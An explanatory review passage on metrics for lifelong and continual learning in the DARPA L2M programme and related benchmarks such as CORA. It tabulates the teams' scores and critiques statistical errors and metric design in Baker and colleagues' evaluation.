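*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) addressed the same problem outside L2M, with a set of benchmarks for reinforcement learning and three metrics. Continual Evaluation plots the score on every task throughout training. Forgetting is the drop in a task's score from its best after any earlier task to its value after a new one. Zero-Shot Forward Transfer is the score on a task before the system has trained on it, minus the score of an untrained system. The conference version of *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2022) lists "Isolated Forgetting" in place of Forgetting.

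The 2021 version divides both differences by the highest score the system reaches on the task during the run, then multiplies by 10 for readability. In the worked example, this gives a forgetting score of 10 × 9/90 = 1.0 for task A after the system learns B, and a transfer score of 10 × 11/81 = 1.36 from A to B. A positive forgetting score means the system got worse at the task, whereas in APL's PM a negative score means this. Because CORA uses differences, a 10-point gain counts the same at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, so its transfer score is steadier than APL's ratio.

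CORA has no single-task expert. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that training one might be the most accurate way to measure forward transfer, but it would roughly double the computing needed. They wanted a benchmark that more laboratories could run, so CORA can't show whether a system would have done better by learning each task separately. RP does make that comparison, and Baker and colleagues considered it the most robust of their five metrics.

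Learning efficiency, which Vogelstein and colleagues proposed in their L2M talk, is the expected error on a task using only that task's data, divided by the expected error using all the data. It is the product of forward efficiency, which measures the help from earlier tasks, and backward efficiency, which measures the help from later ones. Suppose a system's error on a task is 20 percent using that task's data alone, 16 percent after it has also learned from earlier tasks, and 10 percent after it has learned from later tasks as well. Forward efficiency is 20/16 = 1.25, backward efficiency is 16/10 = 1.6, and learning efficiency is 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.0.

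APL's metrics don't combine this way, so FT and BT can't be multiplied to give RP. Forward efficiency, unlike FT, also includes the system's practice on the task itself, so it can reflect benefits that appear only once practice begins. Vogelstein and colleagues report logarithms, so the threshold is 0 instead of 1, and a doubling and a halving cancel out.

Their measure has its own weakness at the other end of the scale, because cutting the error from 2 percent to 1 percent gives the same ratio as cutting it from 40 percent to 20 percent. It is also easier to apply to recognizing objects, where an error of zero has an obvious meaning, than to driving, where a perfect reward is hard to define. In Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, the same group suggests that researchers may sometimes want to require both forward and backward gains before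 calling a system a continual learner. APL set a threshold for each metric but did not specify how many thresholds a system had to pass.

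## What the systems scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Baker and colleagues report results for 18 configurations, some of which are successive versions of one system, while others are the same version in a different test or with one component changed. The table gives each configuration's average score over its lifetimes. Bold marks an average significantly above its threshold (0 for PM, 1 for the rest) in a one-tailed t-test at the 5 percent level. The test compares the gap between the average and the threshold with the uncertainty in the average, so a high average can fail if the scores vary a lot between lifetimes.

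| Configuration | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pennsylvania, recognition, DF-CNN | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | **1.94** | **1.61** |
| Pennsylvania, recognition, META-KFO | −20.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 | **2.38** | **3.40** |
| Pennsylvania, search, M12 | −60.1 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pennsylvania, search, M15 | −14.0 | **1.95** | **1.19** | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| Pennsylvania, search, M18 | 4.4 | **3.11** | **1.11** | 0.88 | 0.83 |
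| Teledyne, full system | **0.56** | **11.69** | 1.00 | **1.03** | **2.74** |
| Teledyne, without component C5 | **1.68** | **10.47** | **1.02** | **1.01** | **2.33** |
| HRL, condensed | −0.24 | **10.02** | **1.19** | **2.49** | **10.02** |
| HRL, dispersed | −2.21 | **10.71** | **1.10** | **1.85** | **6.25** |
| HRL, dispersed, weaker consolidation | 0.26 | **9.52** | **1.27** | **2.07** | **3.23** |
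| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 | **4.6** | **2.3** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | **15** | **4.2** | **2.7** | **5** | **5.8** |
| SRI, condensed, M12 | −3.70 | **1.15** | 1.00 | 0.91 | **12.22** |
| SRI, condensed, M15 | −5.68 | **1.42** | **1.14** | **1.18** | **19.37** |
| SRI, condensed, M18 | −3.05 | **1.42** | 1.00 | **1.17** | **16.18** |
| SRI, alternating, M12 | −7.44 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.80 | **4.74** |
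| SRI, alternating, M15 | −8.82 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.90 | **7.11** |
| SRI, alternating, M18 | −6.13 | **1.85** | 0.87 | 0.91 | **5.89** |

The two Teledyne rows seem to be swapped in the paper's tables of test results, because the t-values printed for the system without C5 match the full system's averages over 12 lifetimes. The bold type here assumes they are swapped.

### What the groups found

Pennsylvania's search robot improved the most. At month 12, the group tested whether intrinsic motivation (rewards that a system generates for itself) would help the robot reuse what it knew, but the robot forgot badly, with a PM of −60.1. The group switched to LPG-FTW, a method that separates what the tasks have in common from what is specific to each, and PM rose to −14.0. By month 18, tuning for PM had raised it to 4.4. The severe forgetting had gone, but with a standard deviation of 11.3, the score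 is not good evidence that old skills were improving. The robot still scored below its single-task experts on both RP and SE. LPG-FTW had compared better with such experts in its developers' original experiments, and the group suspected that realistic homes made learning harder.

The month-12 robot's average BT of 1.20 is weak evidence that new learning improved old skills, because it came from about four lifetimes and had a standard deviation of 1.56. A few large ratios can raise such an average above 1 even when many of the ratios show losses.

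Pennsylvania's group compared two object recognition methods and chose DF-CNN for its stability. The other method, META-KFO, is designed to adapt quickly and had twice the sample efficiency of DF-CNN, but it forgot far more. META-KFO's forward transfer (FT) was exactly 1.00 in every lifetime because it adapts only after it has seen data from the new task, and the testers measure FT before that.

When Teledyne removed C5, the component that consolidates its drone's memory, PM rose from 0.56 to 1.68 and FT fell from 11.69 to 10.47. C5 therefore seems to give the drone a better start on new tasks but make it slightly worse at retaining old ones. Baker and colleagues describe the full system's scores as covering all its runs, but Aguilar-Simon and colleagues give identical figures for the condensed scenario alone. The condensed scores beat DARPA's targets for FT and SE but not for the other three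 metrics. In the dispersed scenario, the full system averaged −0.18 on PM and 0.96 on RP, just below both thresholds.

HRL's experiment was the most informative of the five because the group made a prediction and then changed a single setting. Part of its driving system protects old skills by making the network's weights stiffer, or harder to change. The group predicted that too much stiffness would do harm in the dispersed scenario. It cut the stiffness to 10 percent of its usual value and compared 15 lifetimes with 15 matched ones at full strength:

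| | Full stiffness | 10 percent | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PM | −2.73 | 0.26 | 0.055 |
| RP | 1.57 | 2.07 | 0.022 |
| SE | 7.07 | 3.23 | 0.0026 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if stiffness had no effect. BT also rose and FT fell slightly, but neither change was significant. Weaker protection therefore improved learning overall and may also have reduced forgetting.

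HRL's comparison of the two scenarios is less clear. The paper states that every metric was lower in the dispersed scenario, but its table shows a slightly higher FT there (10.71 against 10.02). Only the difference in RP is significant at the 5 percent level.

In Roundworld, the simpler of Argonne's two simulators, the group's algorithm passed on all five metrics. In L2Explorer it passed only on forward and backward transfer. Its performance maintenance score was 15 in Roundworld and −4 in L2Explorer, and its relative performance was 5 in Roundworld and 1.2 in L2Explorer. The group had built the same tasks in both simulators, so the choice of simulator alone can change whether a system passes.

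*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) describes how SRI's StarCraft system alternates between two phases. While "awake", an ordinary reinforcement learner practices the current task. While "asleep", a second copy learns to imitate the first one's recent decisions, mixed with replayed or artificially generated examples from older tasks. By month 18, the system passed on forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency in the condensed scenario, but its performance on earlier tasks still declined, with a performance maintenance score of −3.05.

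SRI's group also tested a plain learner with no lifelong-learning components. In the condensed scenario, its PM was −3.41, better than the −5.68 of SRI's month-15 core system. When SRI added a component that detects a task change and then starts the sleep phase, the core system's PM rose to −0.53. Baker and colleagues call that improvement significant. But if the figures in brackets are standard errors, as the caption states, the difference of 5.15 has a standard error of about 5, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The paper leaves out the plain learner's FT "for brevity", so readers can't tell whether SRI's good FT came from the system or from the similarity of its combat tasks.

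### Counting the passes

Baker and colleagues give two totals for the scores that met their thresholds. The text has 52 out of 90, and the caption under the table of p-values has 45 out of 85. Counting significant results from the t-values in the paper's appendix gives 49 out of 90:

| | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Configurations that pass, out of 18 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 49 |

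The caption may date from an earlier draft with 17 configurations, since leaving out any one of the five configurations that passed four tests gives exactly 45 out of 85. The figure of 52 is harder to explain.

Some of the p-values are also wrong. In Pennsylvania's rows, 11 entries combine a p-value below 0.05 with a negative t-value. A negative t-value means that the average was below the threshold, so a one-tailed test for exceeding it must give a p-value above 0.5. For example, the search robot's worst result, its month-12 PM score, has a t-value of −5.59 and a printed p-value of 0.00565, which on its own would make the result look like a success. The correct p-value is about 0.994. It looks as though someone dropped the minus signs before calculating the p-values.

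The headline figure for forgetting, 3 passes out of 18, also comes from a stricter test than it might seem. A PM of zero means that the system forgot nothing, but passing required a score significantly above zero, so a system that forgot nothing would still fail unless it also improved at its old tasks. A fairer test, which looks for change in both directions, shows that three configurations improved at old tasks, 11 got significantly worse, and four showed no clear change. Among the 11, the losses range from less than half a point for DF-CNN to 60 points for the month-12 search robot.

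SRI supplied six of the 18 configurations and Teledyne two, and several are early versions that their developers later replaced, so 49 out of 90 is not a success rate for lifelong learning in general.

### Do fast learners forget more?

Baker and colleagues' correlations don't show the trade-off that researchers have long described between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (picking up new ones). They treat PM as a measure of stability and FT as a measure of plasticity, and they consider it unsurprising that systems did well on FT and badly on PM. But the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, is only 0.06 between PM and FT (p = 0.60). HRL's experiment doesn't fit a simple trade-off either, since making the network more plastic seems to have improved its memory.

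The paper also proposes a new trade-off between learning quickly, measured by SE, and learning robustly, measured by PM. The correlation between the two is weak (−0.25, p = 0.03), with one ranking accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Because the paper tests ten pairs of metrics, a p-value of 0.03 for one of them would not be surprising even if no real relationship existed. The correlations also seem to combine results from different environments. If they do, differences between simulators could produce a correlation that does not hold within any of them.

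The main example is Pennsylvania's search robot. Between months 15 and 18, its performance maintenance (PM) rose while its sample efficiency (SE) fell from 1.88 to 0.83. But the month-15 sample efficiency score has a standard deviation of 1.96, larger than the score itself. With 12 lifetimes, the drop is less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The paper has better evidence for the trade-off elsewhere. META-KFO learned faster than DF-CNN but forgot far more, and HRL's weaker consolidation raised PM while halving SE. The trade-off may well be real, but part of it could come from how SE is calculated. A system that keeps improving each time a task returns reaches its peak later, which lowers its SE even if it learned quickly at the start. That would explain how HRL's SE could halve while its RP, which counts all scores along the way, rose by about 30 percent.

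Three other correlations are stronger:

| Pair | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| FT and RP | 0.45 | 0.00003 |
| RP and SE | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| PM and BT | 0.33 | 0.003 |

Baker and colleagues expected RP to correlate closely with SE, and PM with BT, because the formulas in each pair overlap. The correlations were modest, which they took as a reason to keep all five metrics. That is reasonable, although noise in the scores would also weaken the correlations.

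### Limits of the scores

Baker and colleagues discuss most of the weaknesses themselves. They concede that few systems would meet every threshold in real conditions. A more realistic standard would require knowing how difficult each task is and how much learning one task can help with another, which they considered outside the scope of the work. They also found a clear pass mark "extremely useful" for interpreting the scores. It is more useful for tracking one system over time than for deciding whether a system is good enough to deploy.

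The evaluators included every run, which can make a poor learner look better than it is, since a system that never learns a task has nothing to forget and can score close to 0 on PM. They argue that nobody could tell in advance whether a given sequence was learnable, and that finding out by experiment would have taken too many resources. They recommend a minimum score for future tests, which would solve the problem, but they did not apply one to these results.

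The SE values are the least certain because SE depends on where a noisy curve levels off. HRL's condensed SE was 10.02 with a standard deviation of 13.88. SE can't be negative, so a spread that wide means a few lifetimes had very high scores. For such lopsided data, Baker and colleagues recommend counting how many lifetimes exceed the threshold and testing that count, but they used the ordinary t-test to compare the published scores with the thresholds.

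The choice of raw score can matter more than any of this. Teledyne's accuracy measure gave partial credit when the drone answered "unknown", while precision counted only confident answers. Measured by accuracy, the month-12 system had a corrected PM of 1.99. When Teledyne reran the system and logged precision, PM was −32.24 and BT fell from 0.99 to 0.65. The metrics can be used in any domain, but they can't correct for a raw score that hides forgetting.

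Repeating a test could also change the result. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues give the month-15 system's PM in the condensed scenario as −5.24 in one table and −1.94 in another. This difference is larger than the improvement they report for the month-18 system, from −1.94 to 0.56.

### Separating the learner from the test

The hardest problem is that a score depends on the test as well as the system. Argonne's algorithm was the same in both simulators, but its scores were very different. Baker and colleagues list metrics that account for the relationships between tasks as future work.

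Another APL team had already tried to separate an algorithm's properties from the effects of the tasks and scenario used to test it. In *Latent Properties of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Rivera, Ashcraft and colleagues (2022) argue that the structure of the tasks and scenario confounds existing metrics. Their method, CLAMP, uses a surrogate model, a simple mathematical stand-in for the learning system, with a few adjustable values that represent underlying properties of the algorithm. CLAMP estimates those properties by finding the values that best fit the scores the real system produced over a lifetime. It doesn't require any knowledge of how the system was built.

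The researchers first tested CLAMP on synthetic data with known properties, to check whether it could recover them. They then fitted the surrogate to real learning algorithms on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), and on Atari games.

The second test is weaker evidence than the first. A close fit shows that the surrogate can reproduce the scores, but nobody knows the true properties of a real algorithm, so the estimates can't be checked. The surrogate also treats transfer between tasks as linear, which may be too simple for some learners. The tests did not include any of the five L2M systems, so CLAMP can't show how much of Argonne's or Teledyne's results came from the system and how much from the tasks.

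### Use of the metrics in 2025 and 2026

Some later researchers have adapted the metrics. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) cites both of APL's metrics papers as the basis for its measures of forward transfer and performance maintenance. It tests two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on a reasoning problem that they learn in two stages.

Its forward transfer (FT) score has the same name as APL's but a different formula. The researchers count how many passes through the training data a model needs to reach 90 percent accuracy in the first stage, then divide by the number it needs in the second. A model that needs 40 passes and then 10 would score 4. This formula measures faster learning, which APL's doesn't, so the two sets of FT scores aren't comparable.

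APL's test environment has had some notice too: *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes L2Explorer among its references.

Other recent work takes its metrics from different sources. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), on robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, traces the continual-learning metrics it calls standard to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, among others. *LifeMem* (2026), on memory for language-model agents, also uses other researchers' metrics. Its "backward transfer" compares the score on a task after all training with the score just after learning that task, which is closer to APL's PM than to APL's BT.

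*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) also shows how a single score can hide differences between methods. It compares methods for automatically improving AI agents and averages their results over three stages. GEPA and Meta Harness had similar averages of 66.0 and 64.6 percent, but GEPA had overfitted to the first set of tasks, while Meta Harness carried over well to new tasks and then stopped improving. APL and the L2M teams had dropped the idea of a single score for much the same reason.
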